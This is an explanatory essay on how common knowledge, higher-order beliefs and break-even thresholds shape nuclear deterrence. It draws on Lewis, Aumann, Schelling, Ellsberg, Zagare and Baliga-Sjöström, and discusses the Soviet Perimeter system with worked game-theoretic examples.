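# Common knowledge in nuclear deterrence: what each side knows about what the other knows, and what happens when detection fails

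## What does it mean that the United States knows that Russia knows?

Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack by making the would-be attacker expect unbearable damage in return, so a weapon that the other side has never heard of does not deter. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on this. The Soviet Union has installed a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if nuclear weapons strike Soviet soil. The Soviet ambassador tells the American president about the machine only after a deranged American general has sent bombers to attack. Moscow had been saving the news for a Party Congress the following Monday because "the Premier loves surprises", a line quoted in *Steven Pinker — the problem with ‘common knowledge’* (Maier, 2025).

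Maier was reviewing the most recent popular account of the idea behind the joke, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2025). The idea is *common knowledge*, a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. Pinker warns readers to set aside the looser everyday meaning, something that most people happen to know. He claims that common knowledge lets people coordinate, that is, make choices that benefit each of them only if the others make matching choices. Two nuclear powers that hold their fire are in roughly that position, and Maier lists nuclear deterrents among the things Pinker explains this way, along with bank runs and Super Bowl advertising.

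A *first strike* is a nuclear attack by a side that has not yet been attacked. It usually targets the other side's nuclear forces, since destroying them is the surest way to limit the reply. A side has *second-strike capability* if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines, which are hard to find, are the standard example. When both sides have this capability, whichever attacks first brings about its own ruin, a condition strategists call *mutual assured destruction*. The condition is physical, but leaders are restrained by their belief in it, and they may doubt it when it exists or believe in it when it does not.

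### Climbing the ladder

Let $F$ be the fact that Russia can retaliate after an American attack. We write $K_U F$ for "the United States knows $F$" and $K_R F$ for "Russia knows $F$", where "the United States" and "Russia" mean the handful of people on each side who would decide whether to fire.

Suppose first that $F$ is true and nobody in Washington knows it. An American attack would then be catastrophic for both countries, but American leaders would have no reason to expect that. This was the situation with the Doomsday Machine.

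Now let American leaders learn of it, so that $K_U F$ holds. They expect a first strike to cost them their own cities, and they refrain. This is a *first-order belief*, a belief about the facts, and it is deterrence in its simplest form. It is also the only belief missing in *Dr. Strangelove*. Maier offers the film as an illustration of common knowledge, but a discreet word to the people able to order an attack would have supplied what was lacking. (Whether the film's general would have cared is another matter.)

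Russia has to know $F$ as well. The forces are Russian, but whether they would survive depends on how well the United States can find and hit them, which Russian commanders can only estimate. If they doubt their second-strike capability, they have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before a U.S. strike can destroy their forces.

A *second-order belief* is a belief about what the other side believes. Suppose that American leaders know $F$ and are not considering an attack, but Russian leaders suspect that the Americans believe they have located every Russian submarine. Russian leaders then prepare for an attack. They might raise the alert level of their forces or, in the worst case, strike first. If Russia instead knows that the United States knows $F$, written $K_R K_U F$, it no longer has this reason to fear an attack.

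In the other direction, $K_U K_R F$ means that the United States knows that Russia knows its own forces can retaliate. American leaders can therefore assume that Russian leaders feel no pressure to use their missiles before losing them, and can interpret a Russian exercise or a sudden movement of submarines with that in mind.

One rung higher, $K_U K_R K_U F$ means that the United States knows that Russia knows that the United States knows $F$. Without this knowledge, Washington could reason, "We know that an attack would be suicide, but the Russians may think we don't know it. If so, they expect us to attack, and they may attack first." Knowing that Russia knows rules out this worry. Each higher rung rules out a similar worry about the rung below, though the sentences soon become impossible to follow. How many rungs deterrence needs is disputed.

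All of this concerns Russia's ability to retaliate. Knowledge about the United States' ability to retaliate after a Russian attack has its own levels, with the two countries' roles reversed.

### Two definitions of common knowledge

A fact is *mutual knowledge* when each side knows it, whether or not either knows that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens with an example in which every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has. Let $M^1(F)$ mean that both sides know $F$, let $M^2(F)$ mean that both know $M^1(F)$, and so on. Then $F$ is common knowledge when all of $M^1(F), M^2(F), M^3(F), \dots$ hold.

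Reciprocal knowledge is easily mistaken for common knowledge. *Do You Know What I Know?* (Rothman, 2025) explains Pinker's concept of common knowledge to New Yorker readers as the case in which I know that you know and you know that I know. Pinker calls that *reciprocal knowledge* and pictures it as two people who each spy on the other through a keyhole. Each sees the other looking at something, and neither realises that the other has seen them looking.

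The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis in the 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis began with the situation that produces the beliefs and derived the ladder from it. In the passage that Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reproduces, $F$ is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs $A$ holds and meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that $A$ holds.
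2. $A$ indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that $A$ holds.
3. $A$ indicates to everyone that $F$.

$A$ indicates $F$ to someone if having reason to believe $A$ would thereby give that person reason to believe $F$. Write $B_U$ for "the United States has reason to believe" and $B_R$ for the same of Russia. Conditions 1 and 3 together yield $B_U F$. By condition 2, $A$ also indicates to the Americans that the Russians have reason to believe $A$. If the Americans have reason to think that the Russians draw the same conclusions from $A$ as they do, then $A$ indicates to them that the Russians have reason to believe $F$, which yields $B_U B_R F$. Applying the same argument to each result yields the next level, without end.

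Lewis's argument needs the premise that both sides share their background information and their standards of inference. He gave no formal proof of the step that rests on this premise, and Vromen treats the step as an axiom. Friends at a dinner table probably satisfy the premise, but two secretive general staffs may not. A Russian missile test might convince Moscow that its missiles would get through, while American analysts watching the same flight might see a missile fired under ideal conditions by a crew that had weeks to prepare.

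Lewis's ladder consists of reasons to believe, which nobody has to think through one by one. These reasons can support a false belief, which is why Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge". If Russian submarines had a hidden defect that neither side suspected, both could have every reason to believe $F$, and American leaders would hold back just as firmly as if $F$ were true.

The mathematician Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) first states the endless ladder in words, then replaces it with a test that takes finitely many steps when there are finitely many possible states. For each side, the test groups together the possible states of the world that the side cannot tell apart. A side knows $F$ if $F$ is true in every state of the group that contains the true state. The test then starts from the true state, adds every state that either side cannot distinguish from it, then every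 state that either side cannot distinguish from those, and so on until there are no new states to add. $F$ is common knowledge if it is true in all the states collected. In Aumann's notation, with $P_U$ and $P_R$ for the two groupings, the collected set is the member of $P_U \wedge P_R$ that contains the true state, and $F$ must include it.

A made-up case with three possible situations illustrates the test. In "Confirmed", Russia's forces would survive an attack and American intelligence has secretly established this. In "Unconfirmed", they would survive but American intelligence cannot tell. In "Vulnerable", they would not survive, and American intelligence cannot tell. Russian leaders know whether their forces would survive, but not what American intelligence has found out.

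| True state | Can Russia retaliate? | States American leaders think possible | States Russian leaders think possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Yes | Confirmed | Confirmed, Unconfirmed |
| Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed, Vulnerable | Confirmed, Unconfirmed |
| Vulnerable | No | Unconfirmed, Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Suppose the true state is Confirmed. American leaders know $F$, and so do Russian leaders, because it holds in both of the states they think possible. The Americans also know that the Russians know. But the Russians do not know that the Americans know, because they think the state might be Unconfirmed, in which case the Americans would think Vulnerable possible. $F$ therefore fails Aumann's test for common knowledge, since the same path leads from Confirmed to Unconfirmed to Vulnerable, where $F$ is false. Although both governments are certain that Russia's forces are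 not vulnerable, the vulnerable state still affects what Russia does, because Russian leaders must allow for Americans who take it seriously.

Aumann used a four-state example with the same structure to show the limits of the paper's main theorem, which says that two people who start from the same probabilities must agree on the chance of an event if their later estimates of it are common knowledge. In the example, one person puts the chance at 1/2 and the other at 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, but they go on disagreeing because the figures are only mutual knowledge. So if Washington and Moscow openly and persistently disagree about the odds that a first strike would succeed, they either started from different probabilities or do not trust each other's stated figures or reasoning.

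### Public events and secrets

Suppose a Russian missile submarine evades an American search for weeks, then surfaces beside the ships hunting it, in full view of both crews. Suppose too, generously, that both governments take this as proof that the submarine force would survive an attack. Each side then strikes out Vulnerable in the table and sees the other do so. Only Confirmed and Unconfirmed are left, $F$ is true in both, and no chain of "perhaps they think" leads to any other state. Both sides gain every level of "they know that we know" at once, without having to work through the levels one by one. Aumann's general rule is that if two people are present at an event and see each other there, the event becomes common knowledge.

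A public event can create common knowledge even when it tells people nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a puzzle about diners at a barbecue, two of whom have sauce on their faces without knowing it. Each of the two sees the other's face, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each of the two then reasons that if his own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second. They already knew what the cook told them, but until the announcement neither could be sure that the other knew it, and without that neither could work out that his own face was messy.

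Secret intelligence works differently, because it can add a level to one side's knowledge without the other side finding out. If Russia learns what American intelligence has discovered, and the United States finds this out by reading a Russian cable, then Washington knows that Moscow knows that Washington knows $F$. But Washington has to hide that it reads the cables, so Moscow can't know that Washington knows this. A spy in Washington could tell Moscow, but Moscow would then have to hide its spy, so Washington would not know that Moscow had found out. No finite number of such discoveries produces common knowledge.

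Ordinary people seem to grasp the difference, though not perfectly. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 adults cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. In one version the guards stand in the open and see each other see it; in another, bookshelves hide them from each other. Participants then judged whether one guard would be justified in holding an eighteen-layer belief of the form "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes...". When the guards stood in the open, 89.5% thought so, compared with 17.5% when the shelves hid them.

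That 17.5% should have been zero, and participants also gave the hidden guards about 30 to 35 points out of 100 for beliefs about each other that the guards had no grounds to hold. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, crediting a character with one more layer than the story supported, until the third caught it. A general staff convinced that its submarines are safe might just as easily assume that the other side knows it too, though a study using cartoons about spilled coffee is weak evidence of how generals reason.

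Each government's beliefs about $F$ depend heavily on what it can observe. *Launch detection* means seeing the other side's missiles after launch, first with satellites that pick up the heat of the rocket motors and then with radar. *Locating forces* means finding the other side's submarines, mobile missiles and silos before anyone has fired. A side that gets good enough at locating forces can make $F$ false.

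## How many layers of knowledge does deterrence need?

A belief high up the ladder matters only if it could change somebody's decision, and that depends on what each side stands to lose by waiting and by striking. Suppose each side has to choose between the two without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one side gets. (From here on $F$ is a payoff, and no longer the fact that Russia can retaliate.)

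| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | $V$ (peace) | $S$ (the other side strikes first) |
| This side strikes | $F$ (this side strikes first) | $W$ (both strike at once) |

Let $q$ be the probability that this side gives to an attack by the other. Waiting is then worth $(1-q)V + qS$ on average, and striking is worth $(1-q)F + qW$. The two are equal when

$$(1-q)(V-F) = q(W-S).$$

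The left-hand side is what a strike throws away if the other side was going to hold its fire. The right-hand side is what a strike saves if an attack was coming anyway. Solving for $q$ gives the *break-even belief*, above which a side does better by attacking than by waiting:

$$q^* = \frac{V-F}{(V-F)+(W-S)}.$$

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". In his version, a side that strikes gets the same payoff whether or not the other side strikes too, so $W = F$.

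Two made-up cases show how far the threshold can move. The numbers measure how leaders rank gambles, so an outcome worth −10 is as bad as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and a 90 per cent chance of peace.

| | Vulnerable forces | Secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0 | 0 |
| $F$ | −10 | −98 |
| $W$ | −50 | −99 |
| $S$ | −100 | −100 |
| Break-even belief | 10/60, about 17% | 98/99, about 99% |

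With vulnerable forces, a first strike destroys most of the other side's weapons and the attacker gets off lightly. With secure forces the attacker loses nearly everything whoever goes first. The *first-strike advantage*, how much better a side does by striking first than by taking the first blow, is $F - S$, which is 90 points in one case and 2 in the other. (Ellsberg's version of the formula gives thresholds of 10 and 98 per cent, so the simplification changes little.)

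Suppose a week of crisis raises one side's estimate of $q$, the chance that the other will attack, from 5 to 30 per cent. If its forces are vulnerable, waiting is worth −5 and striking −12 at the start of the week. By the end, waiting is worth −30 and striking −22, so the side attacks. If its forces are secure, it still waits, because striking at 30 per cent is worth only −98.3. It would do better to wait even if it put the chance of attack at 90 per cent.

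In both cases a side that expects the other to wait should wait, and a side certain of an attack should strike. This makes deterrence look like a coordination problem, which is why Pinker's argument about common knowledge seems to fit it. But with secure forces, matching the other side's strike gains only one point in a hundred. If $W$ were no greater than $S$, waiting would be best whatever the other side did, and a side could ignore the other's intentions.

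A side's patience depends mostly on the other side's forces. $F$ is so bad for the United States because of Russian submarines. Ellsberg therefore advised American planners to raise the Soviet break-even belief with weapons that would survive an attack without adding much to an American first strike, such as Polaris submarines and hardened or mobile missiles. He warned against a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing missiles in Europe. Soviet bombers and missiles could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly worsen $F$ for Moscow, but they would sharply worsen $S$ because they would be useful in an American first strike. Moscow would then need less evidence of a coming attack before striking, and so would Washington, because it would have more to gain from going first.

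### Which layer does which job

American leaders' first-order belief that Russia can retaliate is what deters them, and it sets $F$ in the payoff table. The Russians' second-order belief that Washington knows they can retaliate affects their estimate of $q$ and lets them stay calm.

If the forces are secure, that second job is hardly needed. Take the Confirmed case from the three-state example above, where common knowledge fails because Russian leaders must allow for Americans who are unsure. Suppose these imagined Americans think the Russian forces are equally likely to be secure or vulnerable. They would expect −54 from striking first and −74.5 from a war in which both strike, so they would strike first only if they thought a Russian attack more than 68 per cent likely. Russian leaders could be quite wrong about what Washington knows and still have little to fear, unless they also think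 Washington is that sure of a Russian attack.

When both sides have vulnerable forces, a 17 per cent suspicion that the other will attack is enough to justify striking first. Each side therefore has to estimate how suspicious the other is, which depends on how suspicious the other thinks they are, and so on. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, modelled this spiral as a game of surprise attack, and Ellsberg thought it mattered most when both sides' thresholds were low. Common knowledge is therefore most valuable to governments with vulnerable forces, while for those with secure forces it is reassuring but not essential.

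### Why would anyone retaliate?

Every number so far rests on the assumption that an attack brings a reply. But once a country's cities are gone, retaliation will not bring them back, and it may provoke another salvo. If its leaders care only about the survival of what is left, they should do nothing, and an attacker who knows this has little to fear. Common knowledge makes the problem worse, because if each government knew the other was coolly calculating, both would know the threat of retaliation was empty.

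In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) objects that classical deterrence theory escapes this only by assuming that players are rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect us to be "vindictive and irrational" if he attacks, and Schelling, who wrote in 1966 that it does not always help to seem "fully rational, cool headed, and in control". Zagare argues that a theorist can derive any policy from contradictory premises, and some classical theorists have favoured letting Iran have the bomb while others have opposed it.

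Zagare and Marc Kilgour built an alternative, Perfect Deterrence Theory, in which players are rational throughout. A threat is *capable* if the opponent prefers the status quo to conflict, and *credible* if the threatener would rather carry it out than give in. A would-be attacker therefore has to judge the other side's preferences as well as its weapons. Deterrence can fail in this theory, and Zagare thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept its Soviet warheads.

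The contradiction is real, but the theory needs less irrationality than Brodie's phrase suggests. Suppose a leader who does not expect to be attacked values peace at 0, an unanswered first strike at +5 and an answered one at −98. Striking is then better than peace only if the chance of retaliation is just under 5 per cent or lower. Few leaders could be 95 per cent sure that a government would not retaliate after they had destroyed its capital. A leader can also exploit this doubt without being mad. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018) points out in a footnote that Schelling used "rational" in two senses, so a player who pursues its goals efficiently might pretend to be unable to think clearly.

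Scholars disagree about how much deterrence depends on such motives. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that purely self-regarding players would prefer striking first to peace as long as they had some chance of destroying the other side's weapons or its will to reply. In the payoff table, $F$ would then exceed $V$, and no value of $q$ would make waiting worthwhile. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, did call for an immediate attack on the Soviet Union. Neither side attacked, and Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are not purely self-regarding.

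In a 2018 reply to Field, Zagare argues that game theory takes preferences as given, and that a president who would rather keep the peace than kill tens of millions is rational by any sensible definition. Zagare has the stronger argument about the definition. But calling the desire for peace or revenge a preference does not explain where it comes from, or how one government can be sure that another has it.

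### A risk that both sides can see

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was to threaten a risk of war rather than a decision to start one. If a government says that it *may* go to war, its opponent will guess that it won't when the time comes. But a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misjudged manoeuvre can make a crisis or a limited war get out of hand, so a government that enters one exposes both sides to a chance of all-out war that neither fully controls. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, where a climber roped to an adversary may slip despite his best efforts.

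His ideal device was a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner shows them the odds and that nobody can stop the box until the Russians comply. The odds have to be low, because both sides face the risk from the moment the box starts. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of catastrophe reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year, so the box is useful only for demands that the other side can meet quickly.

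Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a "recognizable" risk of war. A black box hidden in a basement could create the same risk of killing everyone, but it would not influence anyone. Deterrence may require only that the opponent recognise the risk. Schelling observed that the threat can exist whether or not the threatening government realises it, as long as the Russians see that their own aggression makes the world more dangerous. A crisis that passes without war does not discredit the threat, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

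Forcing an opponent to give something up takes more layers of knowledge. If the threatener can switch the risk off, the opponent may hold out, hoping the threatener's nerve will fail first, and each then has to guess how long the other expects it to hold out. An essay from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, raises a related doubt about whether both sides in a crisis would agree on which has the stronger arsenal, as the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's theory of nuclear superiority assumes.

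The risk also frightens the side that creates it. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025, *International Organization*) models the consequences. A challenger wants something that both sides value, but neither values it enough to start a nuclear war on purpose. The defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which fixes its probability $p$ of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to act, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. If they fight, a nuclear exchange can break out by accident at a rate $n$ per unit of time. Evenly matched armies fight for longer than unevenly matched ones, so they run more risk.

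To deter, the defender needs to satisfy two conditions. War must look bad enough to the challenger, which requires $p$ to be at least $p_C$, and the defender must be willing to fight, which requires $p$ to be at least $p_D$:

$$p_C = \frac{\alpha v_C}{c_C + nN_C}, \qquad p_D = 1 - \frac{\alpha v_D}{c_D + nN_D}.$$

Here $v$ is what each side thinks the prize is worth, $c$ its cost of fighting per unit of time, $N$ its loss in a nuclear exchange, and $\alpha$ a measure of how fast conventional wars end. A higher $n$ lowers $p_C$ and raises $p_D$. For example, $\alpha$ could be 1, with $c$ at 4 and $N$ at 100 for both sides. If both value the prize at 3, the defender needs a 75 per cent chance of winning in a world without nuclear weapons, but only 60 per cent when $n$ is 0.01. If both value the prize at 1, the requirement rises from 75 per cent to 80, because the defender has to be surer of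 winning before it will accept the risk.

Everyone in this model knows all the numbers, including the rate of accidents, so Schelling's condition holds perfectly. Even so, the risk does not always help the defender. Schram's example of a prize that both sides valued highly is West Germany, where nuclear risk could replace some of NATO's soldiers. The model also implies that a government afraid of accidents may use more force to end a war sooner, and Schram reads the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 this way. That case is weak evidence, since governments usually want to put down revolts quickly anyway. However, *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that doubt whether mutual deterrence makes states less competitive, concludes that even these books support the broader idea that fear of inadvertent escalation holds back war.

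### Keeping the enemy guessing

If deterrence needed common knowledge, governments would publish exactly what would make them use nuclear weapons, but none does. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, notes that no nuclear-armed member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made its operational plans public. Russia's 2014 military doctrine reserves the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons when "the very existence of the state is under threat", and leaves Moscow to judge when that is.

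Vagueness of this kind relies on the idea that even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attacker. Schelling thought such vagueness often fails, because an enemy who has to guess only whether the threatener will *want* to act will probably guess correctly that it won't. The enemy faces real uncertainty if the threatener has placed troops in or near a threatened country and cannot itself be sure of staying out of the fight, because the outcome then no longer depends on anyone's preferences alone.

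Russia has also been vague about *launch on warning*, which means firing when incoming missiles are detected, before they land. Its 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that the wording may be there to complicate an attacker's calculations, and that Russia's actual procedures may still favour waiting. If so, the wording has a drawback. American leaders already knew that attacking would be dangerous, but now they also have reason to think that Russia might launch by mistake, which raises their $q$. That increase matters little to a side with a break-even belief of 99 per cent, but a side at 17 per cent can't ignore it.

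### Perimeter

The nearest real counterpart to the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is a Soviet system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. According to Ryabikhin, it entered service in 1986 as a backup means of ordering a launch if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. Special missiles would take off and broadcast the launch order in flight to whatever forces had survived. Moscow kept all information about the system top secret for many years, and the commander of Russia's missile forces did not publicly confirm until 2011 that it existed and was on duty. American planners who hoped to win a war by killing the Soviet leadership had to know about Perimeter to be deterred by it.

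One explanation is that the Soviet Union had no automatic doomsday device to announce. In Podvig's account, the leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which did not itself order a launch. A reserve command post could then act only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. Soviet documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a dangerous period after notifying the adversary. That plan would have answered Kubrick's objection, but it did not win enough support, and Podvig reports that the system never operated automatically.

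Perimeter could also be useful to the Soviet side even if no American knew about it. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they are dead can wait for proof of an attack. In the payoff table, the backup moves $S$ up towards $W$, which raises the Soviet break-even belief. Podvig describes procedures under which Soviet commanders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch, and might have treated a single explosion as an accident. They also did not need many launchers to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

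Explaining Soviet launch procedures to the Americans might have achieved little. Washington was sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Podvig doubts that it would have been any more receptive to the explanation. A government can announce a fact in public and still fail to make it common knowledge if its audience thinks it is lying.

The secrecy did leave Americans to fill in the details themselves. RAND analysts describe the Dead Hand as an automated system that can launch without real-time orders from the leadership, and they list a false alarm in that system among three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. If Podvig is right, the system never worked as they describe, though no official Russian source has explained how much freedom the operators of the reserve command post have.

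## Can each side's fear of the other's fear cause an attack?

An American planner who thinks a Soviet machine might launch by mistake has a reason to fear attack, and a Soviet planner who learns of that fear has a reason to fear an American attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until two governments that both prefer peace go to war. He wrote the paper for RAND and later made it chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

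Schelling's chapter opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot. Or he may shoot because he thinks the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Schelling saw the same structure in business partners who might each run off with the joint funds, and in gang members who might inform on one another.

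### A series that nothing generates

One way to model the burglar's worry is to put a probability on every rung. Let $P_1$ be the chance that the other side would attack even if it felt perfectly safe, $P_2$ the chance that it thinks this of us, $P_3$ the chance that it thinks we think this of it, and so on. The overall chance that it attacks is then

$$1-(1-P_1)(1-P_2)(1-P_3)\cdots$$

The formula can give almost any answer, depending on the later terms. If $P_1$ is 5 per cent and each later term is half the one before, the total is just under 10 per cent. If every term stays at 5 per cent, the total passes 40 per cent after ten rungs and approaches 100 per cent as more are added.

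Schelling gave up this approach because the situation provides no rule for generating the terms of the series. Each term is a separate guess that needs its own evidence, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has the time and stamina for. A special game could produce the whole series, for instance one in which a roulette wheel decides who learns what about whom, but Schelling doubted it would explain much about the general problem. He wanted a model in which a couple of basic numbers would determine all the others.

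### All or nothing

In the game Schelling built instead, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth $h$, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being surprised is worth $-h$. He set $h$ at 0.5, so in the payoff table from the previous section, $V=1$, $F=0.5$, $W=0$ and $S=-0.5$.

Schelling then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it has chosen not to. This basic risk could represent irrationality, an officer who launches the force by mistake, or a government that secretly prefers war. Both sides' risks are common knowledge. If they were secret, he would have had to specify each side's guesses about the other's guesses, and the infinite series would have returned.

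The break-even belief follows from the earlier formula:

$$q^*=\frac{1-h}{(1-h)+h}=1-h.$$

When $h$ is 0.5, a side does better by attacking if the other side's basic risk exceeds 50 per cent. Schelling worked through three cases. In the table, "holding" means choosing not to attack, though the basic risk remains.

| Basic risks | Value to a side if both hold | Value if it attacks a side that holds | Outcome |
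|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both hold |
| 80% and 20% | 0.46 for the 80% side, −0.14 for the 20% side | 0.40 for the 80% side, 0.10 for the 20% side | Both attack |
| 80% and 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

A basic risk of 20 per cent on each side cuts the value of peace from 1 to 0.64, but it doesn't change either side's choice, so neither becomes more than 20 per cent likely to attack.

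In the lopsided case, the erratic side is the one at 80 per cent and the steady side is the one at 20 per cent. The erratic side would prefer that both hold, since 0.46 is more than 0.40. Waiting is too risky for the steady side, so it attacks. The erratic side foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0.

If the steady side's risk stays at 20 per cent while the erratic side's rises from zero to 49 per cent, both still hold back. Just above 50 per cent, both attack for certain. Schelling had expected a "multiplier", in which fear would turn a small probability into a somewhat larger one, but in the game either the basic risks stayed the same or war became certain.

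Common knowledge explains the gap. If the basic risks are too small to make either side strike, both can see this, so neither has to fear a pre-emptive attack or fear that the other fears one. If the risks are large enough, at least one side attacks because of them, and further levels of fear about fear add nothing. Schelling also tried a version in which players take turns, with each turn representing another round of "he thinks I think". Again, either the player with the first turn attacked at once or nobody chose to attack.

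The peaceful half of this result depends on Schelling's assumption that two sides will manage to choose peace if both rank it first and both know this. Yet even at 20 per cent each, a side that expects a deliberate attack gets 0 by attacking and −0.4 by holding, so if both sides expected an attack, both would attack and their expectations would be correct. Schelling conceded that the assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

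The game also shows how a side can gain by giving up a weapon. Suppose the basic risks are 20 and 60 per cent. The steady side would get 0.2 by attacking a side that holds and 0.12 if both held, so it attacks, the other side attacks too, and both get 0. If the steady side's forces were visibly incapable of a surprise attack, it would get 0.08 by holding and 0 by attacking, and both sides would hold. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the company vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

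### Nervous people and divided cabinets

Fear does multiply if people shoot out of nervousness. Suppose that the burglar and the householder each have a chance of shooting equal to 5 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Each man's nervousness then makes the other more likely to shoot, and both chances settle at 10 per cent. If each man added more than the whole of the other's chance, both chances would rise until the two men were certain to shoot.

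Schelling pointed out that fear compounds in this model because the players don't make decisions. Each becomes more likely to shoot as he becomes more frightened, whereas a rational player who reassesses the burglar either shoots or doesn't. A government could still become gradually more likely to attack, even if every minister is rational. If ministers have different thresholds for attacking, and chance decides who attends the meeting, the probability of a majority for war rises smoothly with the estimated danger.

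Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces Schelling's interest in multipliers to his training as a Keynesian economist, when he built models in which changes in spending and income amplify each other. Wilson reports that the all-or-nothing result disappointed Schelling. Schelling then turned to warning systems. Because these systems make errors, a calculating government can adjust its own chance of attacking by mistake.

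### When hostility is private

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) keeps Schelling's assumption that the players are calculating but derives the spiral differently. Each government knows how hostile it is but can only guess at the other's hostility. Each chooses whether to build new weapons, though this choice can also represent a decision to attack.

A leader who strikes loses $c$, and gains $\mu$ if the other side was holding its fire. A leader who holds and is struck loses $d$. In the payoff table, $V=0$, $F=\mu-c$, $W=-c$ and $S=-d$. Leaders differ in $c$, and each knows only their own. A leader with $c$ below $\mu$ is truly hostile and attacks whatever the other side does, while all others prefer peace.

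In Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, every cost between zero and some maximum is equally likely, which makes the spread easy to follow. Take a maximum of 20, with $\mu=1$ and $d=30$, so that 5 per cent of possible leaders are truly hostile. If $p$ is the chance that the other side attacks, a leader does better to strike when

$$c<\mu+p(d-\mu).$$

At $p=5$ per cent the right-hand side is 2.45. Leaders with costs between 1 and 2.45 would have kept the peace with a government they trusted, but they strike for fear of facing one of the hostile 5 per cent. About 12 per cent of leaders now strike, which frightens leaders with slightly higher costs into striking too. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 23, 38, 60, 92 and finally 100 per cent, so even two leaders with a cost of 20, who dread war more than anyone else in the model, attack each other.

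Each round multiplies the previous chance of attack by 1.45 and adds 5 percentage points, so the same kind of equation describes both rational players and the nervous burglar. If $d$ is only 10, the multiplier falls to 0.45 and the chance of attack levels off at about 9 per cent. Half of all leaders have costs above 10, so they would then rather suffer an attack than launch one, and fear cannot make them strike.

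This differs from Schelling's result because of who is there to frighten. Schelling's players share one public threshold of 50 per cent, so a risk of 20 per cent moves nobody. Baliga and Sjöström's leaders have break-even beliefs at every level from zero up, so even a tiny risk tips somebody over, and that leader's attack tips the next. If $G(c)$ is the chance that the other side's cost is $c$ or less, the fear infects everyone, however rare the truly hostile leaders are, when

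$$G(c)\,d\ge c \quad\text{for every possible } c.$$

The left-hand side is what a leader with cost $c$ expects to lose by waiting if every less reluctant leader attacks. The condition fails if enough leaders are reluctant. Suppose 95 per cent of leaders had costs between 14 and 16, with $d$ still at 30. A leader with cost 14 would expect to lose at most 1.5 by waiting, so he would wait.

The spiral therefore poorly describes two states with secure forces. The secure case in the previous section corresponds to a cost of 99 and a loss of 100. For fear to spread that far, each side would have to think there was a roughly even chance that the other's leaders put the cost of nuclear war at 50 or less, and similar chances at every other level. That is hard to believe of leaders who have seen the damage estimates. If the forces are vulnerable, though, optimistic and pessimistic leaders may judge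 the cost very differently.

The fear also need not spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge, as Baliga and Sjöström show. In the example with $d=30$, suppose everyone knew that the American cost was 10. American leaders would need to fear an attack only from the 5 per cent of Russian leaders who are truly hostile, which is too few to make them strike. Any other Russian leader, knowing this, could hold too.

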